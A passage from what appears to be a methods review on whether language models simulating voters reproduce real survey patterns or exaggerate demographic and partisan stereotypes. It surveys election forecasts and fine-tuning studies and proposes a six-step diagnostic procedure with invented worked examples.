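The normalized entropy of the vote shares, H, is 1 when all six parties have equal shares and 0 when one party has everything. Shares of 25, 20, 18, 15, 12 and 10% give an H of 0.97, while 57, 25, 11, 4, 2 and 1% give 0.65. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, H was between 0.96 and 0.98 whatever group the profiles described. In the survey, H ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 across groups with different left–right positions.

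Most of the models had higher entropy than the survey, but this doesn't rule out stereotyping, because entropy doesn't depend on which party leads. If 80% of one group supports the Left and 80% of another supports the far-right AfD, both groups can have the same entropy. This matters less for Qwen, because no party can have more than about a third of the total when H is 0.96. In models with lower entropy, similar values could hide large differences between groups.

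The measured shares also aren't the votes the model would predict. A language model's last step converts differences in its scores into ratios of probabilities, so a small difference inside the model can become a lopsided answer. A flat party signal in the middle of the model is therefore compatible with the near-unanimous answers other researchers have found.

Qwen2.5-7B came closest to the real result overall, but its entropy still didn't match the survey's. In most models trained only to predict text, the signals favoured the AfD, and instruction training shifted them towards the centre-right CDU and other mainstream parties.

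### Training on survey answers

If a model has the wrong picture of voters, training it on surveys might correct that picture. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, tried this with opinions. They trained four models on 3,229 questions from Pew surveys, together with the share of each of 22 groups that gave each answer. The training adjusted the models to minimise

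Σ p(answer) × ln(p(answer) / q(answer)),

where p is the share among real people and q is the model's probability. This sum is zero only when the two match. Unlike training that rewards the single best answer, it penalises a model for giving a 70–30 group a probability near 1.

The researchers tested the models on Pew questions about new topics. They measured the error by Wasserstein distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and grows as the model puts more answers further from where people put them. The results for Llama 2 7B include the parties:

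| Group | Before training | After training | Second sample of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.172 | 0.099 | 0.016 |
| Republicans | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.019 |
| Independents | 0.155 | 0.093 | 0.016 |

Training reduced the model's extra error for Republicans, relative to Democrats, from 0.024 to 0.006. For all three groups, the model's error was still far larger than a second human sample's would be. These errors are distances without a direction, so they don't show whether the model exaggerated the gap between the parties.

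Training also helped with groups that weren't in the training data. For age groups, which Suh and colleagues had left out, it closed 44.7% of the gap between the untrained model's error and that of a second human sample, compared with an average of 46.7% for the 22 groups in the training data. The models also improved on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

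However, such gains don't require a model to learn anything about a particular group. Before training, Llama 2 7B had an average error of 0.173, barely better than the 0.178 from giving every answer the same probability. Learning how Americans usually answer survey questions would have improved its predictions for nearly every group.

Suh and colleagues checked this by naming the wrong group in the prompt. Real people's opinions differ more when their education levels are further apart. The untrained model's errors didn't follow this pattern, so it was hardly using the education label. The trained model's errors did, even for four education groups missing from the training data. Training therefore improved the model's use of group labels as well as the general pattern of its answers.

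### How much of the gain depends on the group?

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, put numbers on a similar comparison. They trained seven models on the World Values Survey, using 46 countries and 150 questions, and tested them on other countries and questions. As a control, they replaced the country in the test prompt with a random one. The table gives average similarity to the real answers, where 1 is a perfect match:

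| Model and country in the prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Base, right country | 0.765 | 0.812 |
| Llama 3 8B Base, random country | 0.764 | 0.787 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, right country | 0.613 | 0.823 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, random country | 0.599 | 0.786 |

For the Instruct model, similarity rose by 0.210 with the right country and by 0.187 with a random one, so about 89% of the gain didn't depend on naming the right country. Across the seven models, this share ranged from about half to nine-tenths. It may be somewhat too high as an estimate of what models learn about people in general, because the random country can resemble the right one.

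Training made the country label matter more. Naming the right country instead of a random one raised the Base model's similarity by only 0.001 before training and by 0.025 after. The answers still varied less between countries than real people's did. The trained Instruct model also did worse on new questions than on new countries. It scored 0.88 on familiar questions for African countries it hadn't been trained on, and 0.78 on new questions for familiar countries.

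Huang, Li and Shao, in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, similarly found that conventional training mostly fits the answer patterns in the training data. They propose also training models on how answers change between people with different backgrounds, which is closer to what a test for stereotypes measures.

According to *Beyond the Mean*, simulated surveys tend to understate how strongly people's traits relate to their answers. Training that gives a trait more weight could therefore improve the simulations, even though it would widen the gaps between groups.

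### Was the survey structure missing or unused?

Training on surveys could improve a model's predictions by teaching it survey structure for the first time or by teaching it to use information it already had. Tam's comparison supports the second explanation for party, because a probe extracted far more information about the author's party than the model's answers contained.

Suh and colleagues found that training on a random quarter of their data produced 72% to 78% of the full improvement in the three models they checked. The models may have learned this quickly because they already contained much of the structure. But they could learn how people generally use survey answers just as quickly, and the results for random countries suggest that this accounts for much of the gain.

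Neither Suh and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues tested vote choice. Holtdirk and colleagues did, by training language models on individual Germans' profiles and reported votes. A single vote contains no percentages, but many votes together can still teach a model the right probability. If 70 of 100 people with the same profile choose one party, the average training penalty for giving that party a probability p is

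−0.7 ln(p) − 0.3 ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.70. Training on votes can therefore correct an overconfident model even if it already has the right majority for every group.

Training also seems to have made the models better at using traits other than party, since leaving party out of the profiles worsened the untrained models' predictions the most. But a regression fitted to the same respondents can learn how those traits relate to the vote without any prior knowledge, so the result doesn't show that the language models already contained these relationships.

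A probe trained to predict votes has the same problem. The activations contain the facts in the profile, so the probe could learn from the training votes how each fact relates to vote choice. It might then predict accurately even if the language model had not learned those relationships.

Researchers could get a clearer answer by leaving a group such as Black Republicans out of the survey training data, then predicting the group's votes with both the trained language model and a regression fitted to the same data. If the language model predicted the group's vote shares much better, it would probably be using something it learned before the survey training. If both did equally well, the survey data alone could explain the result.

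## Elections and countries the model knows less well

A model that predicts a past election correctly may have learned the structure of survey data, or the result may have been in its training data. *Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions* (2024) includes models' answers to direct questions about past elections, one of which gave Trump's share of the 2016 vote as 46.1%, the official figure. News reports also break the vote down by race, gender and age. A model that recalls such a breakdown can predict a group's vote correctly without weighing the facts in a profile or stereotyping anyone.

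### What a change in a group's vote can show

For a past election, recall, survey structure and a mild stereotype can all produce similar numbers. They come apart when a group changes its vote after the model's training text ends. Suppose the Democratic share among Hispanic voters falls from 62% to 52% between two elections, while white voters stay at 42%. The stereotype in this invented example applies θ = 1 to the old shares:

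| What the model does | Hispanic | White | Gap | Gap ÷ new gap | Gap ÷ old gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the change | 52% | 42% | 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Recalls the old result | 62% | 42% | 20 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Stereotypes from the old result | 79% | 24% | 54 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

A model that only recalls the old survey will predict a gap twice as large as the one in the new survey. A researcher who used only the new survey would find a gap amplification of 2 and might attribute it to a stereotype. Comparing the prediction with the old survey too would show that the model is merely out of date.

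A growing gap creates the opposite problem. Suppose young voters move from 52% to 62% Democratic and older voters from 48% to 51%. A model that recalls the old shares predicts a gap of 4 points instead of 11, so it seems to make the groups too alike. A model that stereotypes with θ = 1, starting from the same old shares, predicts 56% and 44%. Its 12-point gap looks almost right, but its shares are 6 and 7 points too low.

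A model's predictions can also reflect a change absent from its training data if the profiles are recent. Some voters who switch to Trump also start to call themselves Republicans or conservatives, so an up-to-date party label gives the model evidence of the switch. Outdated predictions are therefore most likely when the profiles omit party or come from an old survey. Training data that ends before an election can also contain some information about it, because polls and commentary appear long before the vote.

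### Forecasts of the 2024 election

Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-3 matched fewer Hispanic votes in 2020 than in 2016, perhaps because it relied on an outdated pattern. Hispanic voters and young men both moved towards Trump in 2024, so they are the obvious groups to check. But researchers who forecast that election mostly reported results by state, and there is little evidence on either group.

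Li and Yao's forecast gave Harris 100% of Black voters instead of 83%. If the model repeated Biden's 2020 share, about 94%, that could explain part of the error but not a prediction of 100%. The rest could come from a stereotype or from always naming the likelier candidate.

Jiang, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *Matching-LLM*, finished their simulations six days before the 2024 election. GPT-4o chose between Trump and Harris for 6,571 respondents to the 2020 ANES, using demographic profiles that left out party. It gave Trump 319 electoral votes, and he won 312. It got eight states wrong, but the errors nearly cancelled in the total. It gave Harris Georgia, Nevada and Mississippi, worth 28 electoral votes, and gave Trump Maine, Minnesota, New Hampshire, Rhode Island and Virginia, worth 35.

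Averaging each state's 2016 and 2020 results, without any language model, got only two states wrong. Jiang and colleagues had earlier compared GPT-4o with the same averaging method on the 2020 election, using results from 2012 and 2016. The typical error in a party's state share was 13.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for past results. GPT-4o's training data almost certainly included the 2020 results, but it still made large errors when answering as one voter at a time.

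State results contain some information about groups, because

error in a state = Σ (group's share of the state's voters) × (error for that group in the state), summed over all groups.

A national total provides only one such equation, but there are many unknown errors. State totals provide more equations, and knowing a state's mix of voters can rule out some explanations.

For example, GPT-4o gave Mississippi to Harris, and stereotyping the state's many Black voters as Democrats would not by itself explain that error. Harris won only about 38% of the two-party vote there. If Black voters cast 36% of the ballots and 90% of them chose Harris, giving her the other 10% would add 3.6 points, far too little to win the state. GPT-4o must also have predicted too many Harris votes among white Mississippians, unless the sample contained too many Black respondents. That is possible, because the survey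 had only about 129 people per state on average and probably fewer in Mississippi.

In Maine and New Hampshire, where nearly all voters are white, the model erred towards Trump. Together these errors suggest that GPT-4o made white voters in different regions too alike. White Mississippians vote far more Republican than white people in Maine, so a model that predicts something close to the national average for both groups will make such errors. GPT-4o would then fail to reproduce how the effect of race varies by region in the survey data, without necessarily exaggerating the national gap between Black and white voters.

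### The 2026 midterms

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a test on 14 competitive Senate races. Morris, Leff and Enns drew 1,000 artificial voters per state from a detailed population model, which they had adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. GPT-6-sol gave vote probabilities for each voter. The researchers froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

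| | Synthetic voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

These errors concern the margin between the candidates, so the error in each candidate's share is about half as large. The lean can be separated from the rest of the error, because

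(typical error)² = (average lean)² + (spread of errors between races)².

The spread is 6.0 points for the synthetic voters and 5.1 for the polls, so about two-thirds of the difference in squared error is due to the stronger Republican lean. With only 14 races, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

Verasight also compared the differences between groups of synthetic voters with those estimated from the CNN Voter Poll. The two sets of differences had a correlation of 0.79, so the synthetic voters mostly had the direction right. But their differences were too small, whereas an exaggerated demographic stereotype would have made them too large.

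The predicted gaps may also be small because GPT-6-sol gives groups answers that are too alike, or because the forecast relied on the pattern of 2024 while some actual gaps grew. Relying on 2024 would also help explain the Republican lean, since Trump won that year and the artificial electorate was built to match that result. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to compare the predicted gaps with the actual gaps in both 2024 and 2026.

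The largest errors were for young voters, pure independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Many of these people lack a firm attachment to a party, so the result is consistent with a model that relies heavily on the party label. But it is poor evidence of a partisan stereotype, because such voters are hard for any method to predict and may switch sides more often between elections.

Jonaitis and colleagues erred in the other direction. Their forecast for the 2026 House elections put the Democrats 18.7 points ahead, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Polls understated the Democrats by 3.8 points in Verasight's Senate races and may have understated them in the House too. If the House polls were off by the same amount, the true margin was about 12.5 points, and the forecast was still about 6 points too Democratic.

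Their artificial voters were given invented biographies and memories of important events, and some also received news. These additions made the result more Democratic than profiles containing only demographics did. The polls suggested a move in that direction, but the forecast overshot. Li and Yao's longer invented profiles also made predictions more Democratic, so the extra details may themselves have biased the forecast towards the Democrats. Voters who received news produced a larger Democratic lead than those who didn't, though with a wide margin of uncertainty.

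The totals in the two midterm forecasts depend heavily on how researchers built the artificial electorate. One forecast leaned Republican and the other Democratic, so a lean shared by all language models can't explain both. Neither total shows whether the model misjudged some groups, such as Black Republicans or white independents, more than others.

Jiang and colleagues also forecast the 2026 Senate elections with a model called GPT6-luna. Mixing in past results changed the predicted winner in Texas from the Democrat to the Republican and in Michigan from the Republican to the Democrat, but the forecast for the whole Senate stayed at 52 Republicans and 48 Democrats.

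### Germany: a party label with more than two choices

Germans are more likely than Americans to vote for a party other than the one they identify with, and six parties had a realistic chance of entering parliament in 2017. In *Vox Populi, Vox AI?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on 1,905 respondents to a survey held after that year's election. The profiles, written in German, included party identification and covered much the same facts as those Holtdirk and colleagues used for the same election. The model completed each profile five times.

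The election was well within GPT-3.5's training period, but only 46% of the model's predictions matched the vote respondents reported. It predicted too many votes for the Greens and the Left, and too few for the liberal FDP and the far-right AfD. The table uses F1 scores to compare GPT-3.5 with a regression fitted to the same respondents. F1 combines the share of a party's voters that a method correctly identifies with the share of its predictions for that party that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

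| Party | Respondents who identify with it | Of these, voted for it | F1, GPT-3.5 | F1, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 28.9% | 70.8% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| SPD (centre-left) | 19.0% | 67.0% | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Greens | 10.1% | 75.1% | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Left | 8.6% | 67.7% | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| FDP | 5.3% | 74.0% | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| AfD | 4.5% | 77.1% | 0.33 | 0.58 |

Von der Heyde and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 predicts "typical" voters such as partisans well but does worse when a profile gives no party. This would explain its trouble with the AfD and the FDP, since by their figures only about four in ten of each party's voters identified with the party. The regression did much better on both parties, so the profiles contained useful information that GPT-3.5 missed. For example, wanting less immigration went with a lower chance of voting Green in both the survey and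 the predictions, but it went with a higher chance of voting AfD only in the survey.

The model also failed more often to predict a vote for people without a party. It gave no vote for 78 people, even after two more attempts. Two-thirds of them identified with no party, compared with 22% of everyone else.

But GPT-3.5 can't simply have followed the party label. Predicting that all partisans vote for their own party would be right for 54.7% of the sample, even if every other prediction was wrong. Predicting "did not vote" for people without a party would raise this to about 59%. GPT-3.5 scored well below both figures. Even if all its correct answers were for partisans, it must have departed from the label for at least 11% of them. In some of these cases it probably predicted that the person didn't vote, which it did too often.

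As with GPT-3 and weak partisans in the United States, these departures are evidence against a strict partisan stereotype, but they made the predictions worse overall. The regression scored 0.62 overall, only slightly better than the simple party rule, even though it was tested on the same people used to fit it.

Comparing regression weights gives better evidence of demographic stereotypes. In GPT-3.5's predictions, living in eastern Germany made a vote for the Left or the AfD more likely, being a woman made a vote for the Greens or the Left more likely, and not having a job made a vote for the SPD or the FDP less likely. None of these effects appeared in the survey regression after controlling for the other items.

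These associations may well be true of the groups as a whole. But if more eastern Germans vote for the Left only because more of them identify with it, living in the east should not change the prediction once the profile states a person's party.

Two things weaken this evidence. Von der Heyde and colleagues compared which effects were statistically significant, but an effect can be significant in one regression and narrowly miss significance in the other even when its size is similar in both. GPT-3.5 also gave too little weight to education, income and religiosity when predicting votes for some parties, so it didn't overuse demographic traits in general.

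A political lean in the models could explain the totals. *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025) found that models favoured the left in several European countries when they voted without being given a type of person to imitate. A general lean would add votes for the Greens and the Left, but it wouldn't by itself create a gap between women and men with the same party and ideology.

Jiang and colleagues' forecast for the German election of February 2025 suggests that models can follow some changes in party support. They used profiles from 2021 and corrected GPT-4o's predictions with results from 2017 and 2021. The forecast gave the AfD 23.9%, and the party won 24.1% of the seats, after winning about 10% of the vote in 2021. It gave the Left 4.5%, but the Left won 10.2% of the seats. GPT-4o could have read about the AfD's rise, which had been in the polls since 2023, but not about the Left's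 recovery, which came only in the final weeks of the campaign.

### Twenty-seven countries at once

In *United in Diversity?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2024) predicted the European Parliament elections of June 2024 for all 27 member states. They used profiles of about 26,000 eligible voters from a survey a year earlier. The profiles gave age, gender, education, occupation, class, type of place, interest in politics, left-right position and two attitudes towards the European Union. The profiles left out party identification, but the prompt listed the parties competing in the person's country.

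In a talk on the results, von der Heyde (2025) reported that GPT-4 Turbo predicted an average turnout of 83%, when the actual average was 49%. It predicted the right winner in 11 of the 27 countries, and its predictions of parties' vote shares were off by an average of 7 to 15 points. Llama 3.1 showed similar patterns, and Mistral 7B couldn't complete the task. Predictions based on demographics alone were even less accurate.

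The errors were larger for parties that were neither green nor left-wing. LMU Munich's *GPT-Based Predictions for the European Elections Differ Greatly From Conventional Polls* (2024) adds that GPT underestimated the far right in Germany. Either a left-wing lean or outdated information would produce these errors, since the Greens had done much better and the AfD worse in the previous European election. The turnout error could simply be due to the prompt, which asked for a single answer, so a person with a 60% chance of voting may have counted as a certain voter.

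Predictions were better for western countries with widely used languages and worse for eastern countries with Slavic languages. Switching to the local language didn't generally help. In the earlier German study, von der Heyde and colleagues suggested that a model might apply American political conflicts to countries where they don't fit. That would be a demographic stereotype, such as assuming that income divides Slovak voters the way it divides Americans.

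The European results can't test this idea, because von der Heyde and colleagues compared the predictions with official election results instead of individual votes. Those results show how many people in Slovakia voted for each party but not how income related to their votes. With a Slovak survey that recorded votes, researchers could check whether the model's weights on traits such as income were closer to those of Slovak or American voters.

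### The Czech case for compressed social knowledge

In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view. They argue that a language model compresses what people have written about society, including real links between social position and voting. If so, a model should be able to reconstruct an election from demographic profiles, even in a country with many parties and a less common language.

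They tested four OpenAI models on the 2021 Czech parliamentary election, with profiles of 3,880 survey respondents. Each profile described the person's gender, age, education, work, income, living standard, interest in politics and place of residence in three levels of detail. It contained neither party nor ideology. The models received the profiles in Czech and returned a probability of voting and a probability for each party. Neruda and colleagues then calculated each party's total as

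share of party p = Σ P(p | profile) × P(voted | profile) / Σ P(voted | profile), summed over all respondents.

This avoids forcing uncertain voters into one party, a problem in many American studies, but it doesn't prevent extreme answers. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model, gave 61% of respondents a zero probability of having voted, when about a third of the electorate didn't vote. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 never gave a probability of zero.

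The best models' average error was about 2.5 points per party, similar to that of the late pre-election polls. Neruda and colleagues acknowledge the role of memory. When they asked GPT-4.1 directly for the election result, its average error was only 0.5 points. They therefore base their argument on the structure of the predictions, which a model couldn't reproduce just by remembering the national result.

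In GPT-4o's predictions, people with a high probability of voting for the centre-right coalition SPOLU also tended to have a high probability of voting for PirSTAN, an alliance of the Pirates and a party of mayors (correlation 0.76). Predicted support for the populist party ANO correlated with support for the far-right SPD (unrelated to the German party) at 0.65, for the Communists at 0.53, and for PirSTAN at −0.81. These groupings match the two main camps of Czech politics. A separate study that followed real voters found many moving within each camp and almost none moving between ANO and PirSTAN. The predicted distances between parties also resembled the distances between the positions political scientists had given them, especially for GPT-4o.

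This is good evidence that the models have learned which kinds of people support which parties, because a model that gave everyone the national result could not have produced it. Neruda and colleagues also checked which traits the models used. Age and education mattered most, which fits research on how education divides voters in many countries.

Most of this evidence would look the same if the models stereotyped voters. Suppose the predicted support for two parties in the same camp depends on one trait x, such as education:

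predicted support = constant + k · x + other influences.

If x and the other influences each have a variance of 1, and the other influences are independent between the parties, the correlation between the two parties is k² / (k² + 1). If the true effect of education is k = 1, the correlation is 0.5. A model that triples the effect produces a correlation of 0.9. Exaggeration makes the camps clearer, so finding them shows that the effects have the right direction but not that they have the right size.

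The comparison with political scientists' ratings has the same limit. Neruda and colleagues rotated and rescaled one map of the parties to fit the other as closely as possible before comparing them. This is reasonable for checking which parties are close together, but it removes any overall difference in scale. The test of which traits matter measures how strongly predictions depend on age or education, but not whether that dependence is as strong as in the survey. Errors for different education groups can still cancel out in the election total.

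One result gives the paper's interpretation slightly more direct support. The analysis included each respondent's reported vote, which the models had never seen. It had the smallest effect of all the variables, but the effect was statistically significant in the larger models. If the analysis controlled for the facts in the profile, the remaining link probably came from combinations of traits that predict real votes, which a stereotype based on single labels would be unlikely to produce. But the effect was small, and it doesn't show whether the main weights were too large.

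Neruda and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors could survive their averaging. Their survey recorded how the 3,880 respondents voted, so they could look for such errors by comparing the weights of education and age in the reported votes with those in the predictions. The comparison would be especially informative for ANO, because earlier Czech research found that political cynicism explains the party's support better than demographic traits do. An accurate model should therefore give people of different ages and education levels fairly similar chances of voting for ANO, while a model relying on stereotypes would give them very different chances. Repeating the test on the Czech election of October 2025, held after the training data of all four models ended, would also show how much the results depend on memory.

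## A procedure for telling the two apart

Six steps together can separate the four explanations: survey structure, demographic stereotype, partisan stereotype and guessed party. The first is to compare the weights in real votes with those in the predictions, which the Czech survey would allow. Researchers have tried parts of the procedure, mostly on opinions or with profiles that leave out party. Nobody appears to have run all of it on American votes.

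| Step | Tried before? | Survey structure | Demographic stereotype | Partisan stereotype | Guessed party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fit one regression to votes and to predictions | On opinions and German votes | Weights match | Race, gender or age too large relative to party | Party too large, the rest near zero | Weights match if the profile gives party |
| 2. Look for information within each party category | No | Informative, right spread | Informative, spread too wide | No information | Informative, right spread |
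| 3. Check calibration for hard groups | Only roughly | Good | Black Republicans too Democratic | Black Republicans too Republican | Pure independents too close to 0 or 1 |
| 4. Change race, keep party | Only without party | Shift as in the survey | Shift too large | Almost no shift | Shift as in the survey |
| 5. Withhold party and have the model guess it | Only with ideology | Vote averages over the possible parties | Race still matters too much after the guess | No clear prediction | Vote follows the likeliest party |
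| 6. Repeat on a new election | Only for totals and some group gaps | Weights match the new survey | Same excess | Same reliance on party | Same as in step 5 |

A model that recalls published results could pass several of the first five steps on an old election. Step 6 guards against that.

### Preparing the profiles

The survey must contain race, the seven-point party scale, ideology and a reported vote. Chapala and colleagues list the 2020 ANES variables as V201549x for race, V201231x for party and V201200 for ideology. All three come from the pre-election interview, so most people answered them before they voted. Qi and colleagues note that race code 3 means Asian in 2012 and 2016 but Hispanic in 2020, so pooling the years without recoding would mix up the two groups.

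The order and wording of the facts can change the predictions, so both should vary at random. Kumagae and Kaneko gave each simulated respondent one of three instruction formats and one of three profile formats, and shuffled the order of the attributes. A quirk of one template then adds noise instead of shifting every prediction the same way.

The researcher should ask the model for a percentage and use it unchanged. If the model only names a candidate, five runs with the same answer give a share of 0 or 1, which has infinite log-odds. A common fix adds half a vote to each side, so that 5 out of 5 becomes 5.5 / 6 = 0.92. But if the model gives the same answer on nearly every run, this fix largely determines the regression weights.

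### Step 1: one regression, fitted twice

The researcher fits the earlier logistic regression to the reported votes and to the predicted probabilities, with a race-by-party weight that lets race matter more in one party than in the other.

Here is an invented survey of 4,920 voters. The model gives everyone in a row the same probability.

| Group | Voters | Reported Republican vote | Predicted probability |
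|---|---|---|---|
| White Republicans, conservative | 1,600 | 97% | 98% |
| White Republicans, moderate | 400 | 82% | 93% |
| Black Republicans, conservative | 60 | 88% | 52% |
| Black Republicans, moderate | 60 | 52% | 38% |
| White Democrats | 2,000 | 6% | 4% |
| Black Democrats | 800 | 3% | 1% |

With the usual cutoff of 0.50, this model matches 4,618 votes, and the party rule matches 4,620. Both are 93.9% accurate, so accuracy does not reveal a problem.

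To keep the arithmetic short, the first regression leaves out ideology. White Republicans then average 94% in the survey and 97% in the predictions, and Black Republicans 70% and 45%. The weights follow from the log-odds of these averages:

| Comparison | Weight in the votes | Weight in the predictions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican instead of Democrat, white voters | 5.50 | 6.65 | 1.2 |
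| Black instead of white, Republicans | −1.90 | −3.68 | 1.9 |
| Black instead of white, Democrats | −0.72 | −1.42 | 2.0 |

The race-by-party weight, which is the difference between the two race rows, is −1.18 in the votes and −2.26 in the predictions. The race weight grew about 1.6 times as much as the party weight, which suggests a demographic stereotype. If the model had only left out the randomness of real votes, all the ratios would be about equal.

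The sampling error of a log-odds is roughly √(1/R + 1/D), where R and D are the numbers of people in the group who voted Republican and Democratic. For Black Republicans, that is √(1/84 + 1/36) = 0.20. Including the much smaller error for white Republicans gives the survey's race weight of −1.90 a margin of about ±0.43. The model's weight of −3.68 is far outside that range.

Shor and colleagues used ordinary linear regression for policy opinions to avoid complete separation, where a logistic regression has no finite best weight. They also dropped questions on which more than 90% of the simulated answers agreed, which may remove the cases where a model is most one-sided.

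Linear regression measures gaps in percentage points. Among the invented Democrats, the gap between Black and white voters is 3 points in both columns, so a linear regression would find no exaggeration there, although the log-odds weight has doubled. The gap in points matters more to a campaign counting votes, but log-odds are better for studying how the model weighs each fact, so it makes sense to report both.

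### Step 2: does the prediction say anything beyond party?

Recht describes a puzzle in which simulated samples can match a survey's conditional probabilities but show no diversity within a category of people. A useful test of vote predictions is whether differences between the predictions for people in the same category, such as two weak Republicans, are informative about how each person voted.

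Within each of the seven party categories, the researcher fits

log-odds of a Republican vote = a + b × log-odds of the prediction.

If b is 0, the predictions add nothing to the party label. If b is 1 and a is 0, they need no correction. If b is between 0 and 1, they are informative but too spread out, and if b is above 1, they are too close together. Under a strict partisan stereotype, everyone with the same party label gets the same prediction, so b cannot be estimated and the predictions carry no information beyond party.

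For the 2,120 invented Republicans, treated as one category, b is 0.65 with a margin of about 0.11. This rules out a strict partisan stereotype. But for the white Republicans alone,

b = (logit 0.97 − logit 0.82) / (logit 0.98 − logit 0.93) = 1.50.

The model's predictions differ too much between Black and white Republicans, and too little between conservative and moderate ones. Overconfidence alone couldn't produce both errors, because multiplying every log-odds by the same factor k would give a slope of 1/k both among all Republicans and among white Republicans. Researchers should therefore run the test within race as well as within party, wherever there are enough respondents.

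A simpler test would compare the spread of predictions within a party with the spread of real answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* did this for policy opinions in three American surveys. When the profile included party and ideology, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in people's. Within parties, the spread of the models' answers was 41% to 91% of the spread of people's. GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme model on both measures.

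Random answers can also produce spread, however. In the same experiments, raising the temperature, adding backstories or telling the model that real people hold mixed views weakened the excessive links between opinions by making each simulated person answer more randomly. With one model, Qwen, the consistency of a simulated person's repeated answers fell to between 33% and 59% of the human level. This randomness would pass a test of spread but would not raise b, because it is unrelated to how anyone voted.

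Correcting each party's average doesn't help either. Adjusting the answers until the averages are right necessarily removes the excess gap between parties, but it gives the model no information about which Republicans are likely to defect.

A b near 0 could mean that the language model fails to use useful facts in the profile, or that the profile contains none. A regression fitted to half of the respondents and tested on the other half shows which is more likely. If the regression predicts defections within the party and the language model doesn't, the profile contains useful facts that the language model didn't use.

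### Step 3: calibration where party gives little help

Pure independents and cross-pressured voters, such as Black Republicans, liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats, need a separate check because they are too few to affect the overall result. The researcher should choose which groups to check before looking at the predictions.

Comparing the average prediction (45%) with the reported share (70%) is enough to reveal the problem with the invented Black Republicans. For pure independents, the same comparison can miss the problem. If a model gives half of them a 95% chance of voting Republican and the other half a 5% chance, the average is 50%, which may exactly match the reported share even if the model has guessed a party for each person.

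The squared errors reveal the guessing. A calibrated forecaster who gives someone a probability p should expect an average squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 at both 95% and 5%. If a quarter of those confident predictions turn out wrong, the actual figure is

0.75 × 0.05² + 0.25 × 0.95² = 0.2275,

almost five times as large.

A model's stated confidence can't replace this check. Shor and colleagues sorted models' predictions of policy opinions by reported confidence. GPT-5 mini reported high confidence in 89% of its answers and got 71.8% of those right, barely more than its 70.5% overall. High confidence was more useful for Exaone 3.5 32B, an open-weight model from LG, which reported it in 40% of its answers and got 81.3% of those right, compared with 68.6% overall.

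### Step 4: change race and keep party

Next, the researcher changes "white" to "Black" in the white Republicans' profiles, leaves everything else the same and runs the model again. In the invented example, the conservatives' figure falls from 98% to 52% and the moderates' from 93% to 38%. Since 80% of the white Republicans are conservatives, the average for the whole group falls from 97% to 49%, a shift of 48 points.

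The obvious comparison is the survey's gap of 24 points between white Republicans (94%) and Black Republicans (70%). But half of the Black Republicans are moderates, compared with a fifth of the white ones, and the edited profiles keep the white Republicans' ideology. The right comparison gives Black Republicans the same mix:

0.8 × 88.3% + 0.2 × 51.7% = 81%.

The survey's shift is therefore 13 points, with a margin of about 7. The model's shift is 3.7 times as large. Comparing it with the raw gap of 24 points would have given a factor of only 2.

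With a full profile, the researcher can get the survey's figure from the regression in step 1 by predicting each white Republican's vote twice, once with the real race and once with the other, and averaging the differences. This average doesn't estimate what would happen if a person's race changed, because race also carries information about things the profile leaves out, such as church or neighbourhood. A good model should use that information as far as the survey supports it.

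Two more checks make the result easier to trust. Reversing the swap, from Black to white, shows whether the excess depends on the starting profile. Reordering the facts shows how much the predictions move when an edit adds no information.

### Step 5: withhold party and ask for a guess

When a profile omits party, a large effect of race or gender on the predicted vote may come from the party that the model infers. To test this, the researcher uses three prompts for each profile, asking for the probability of each party, the probability of each vote, and the probability of each vote with each party filled in. The prompts should be separate because a party guess in the same context may shift the vote prediction to match it, as may have happened in the simulation by Yu and colleagues.

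If the model averages over the possible parties, its vote probability when no party is given should match the average of its vote probabilities when each party is given, weighted by the probability it assigns to each party. An answer much closer to 0 or 1 than this average means the model has treated the likelier party as certain.

The researcher then regresses the predicted vote on the demographic traits across all respondents, first without the guessed party probabilities and then with them. If the weight on gender nearly disappears when the guess is included, gender probably affects the predicted vote through party. If a large weight remains, the model links gender to the vote in some other way. A regression on the survey data that includes respondents' real party shows how much of that link is justified.

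The model's guess about party can also be a stereotype. If 60% of women with some profile are Democrats and the model guesses 90%, it has exaggerated before predicting any vote, so the guesses need their own comparison with the survey. This step also assumes that the party a model names when asked is the one it uses to predict a vote. Researchers could test that assumption in open-weight models by altering the party information in the activations.

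The task force report by Rothschild and colleagues illustrates validation with a similar task, in which a model fills in party for a survey that didn't ask about it. They suggest checking that the two parties come out about equal and that women, younger people and minorities lean Democratic. These checks would catch a badly broken model, but a model could triple each of those leans and still pass, because the group checks test only the direction of a lean.

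### Step 6: an election the model hasn't seen

The researcher repeats the earlier steps on voters from an election held after the model's training data ended. To avoid mistaking an outdated pattern for a stereotype, the researcher compares the weights with both the old and new surveys.

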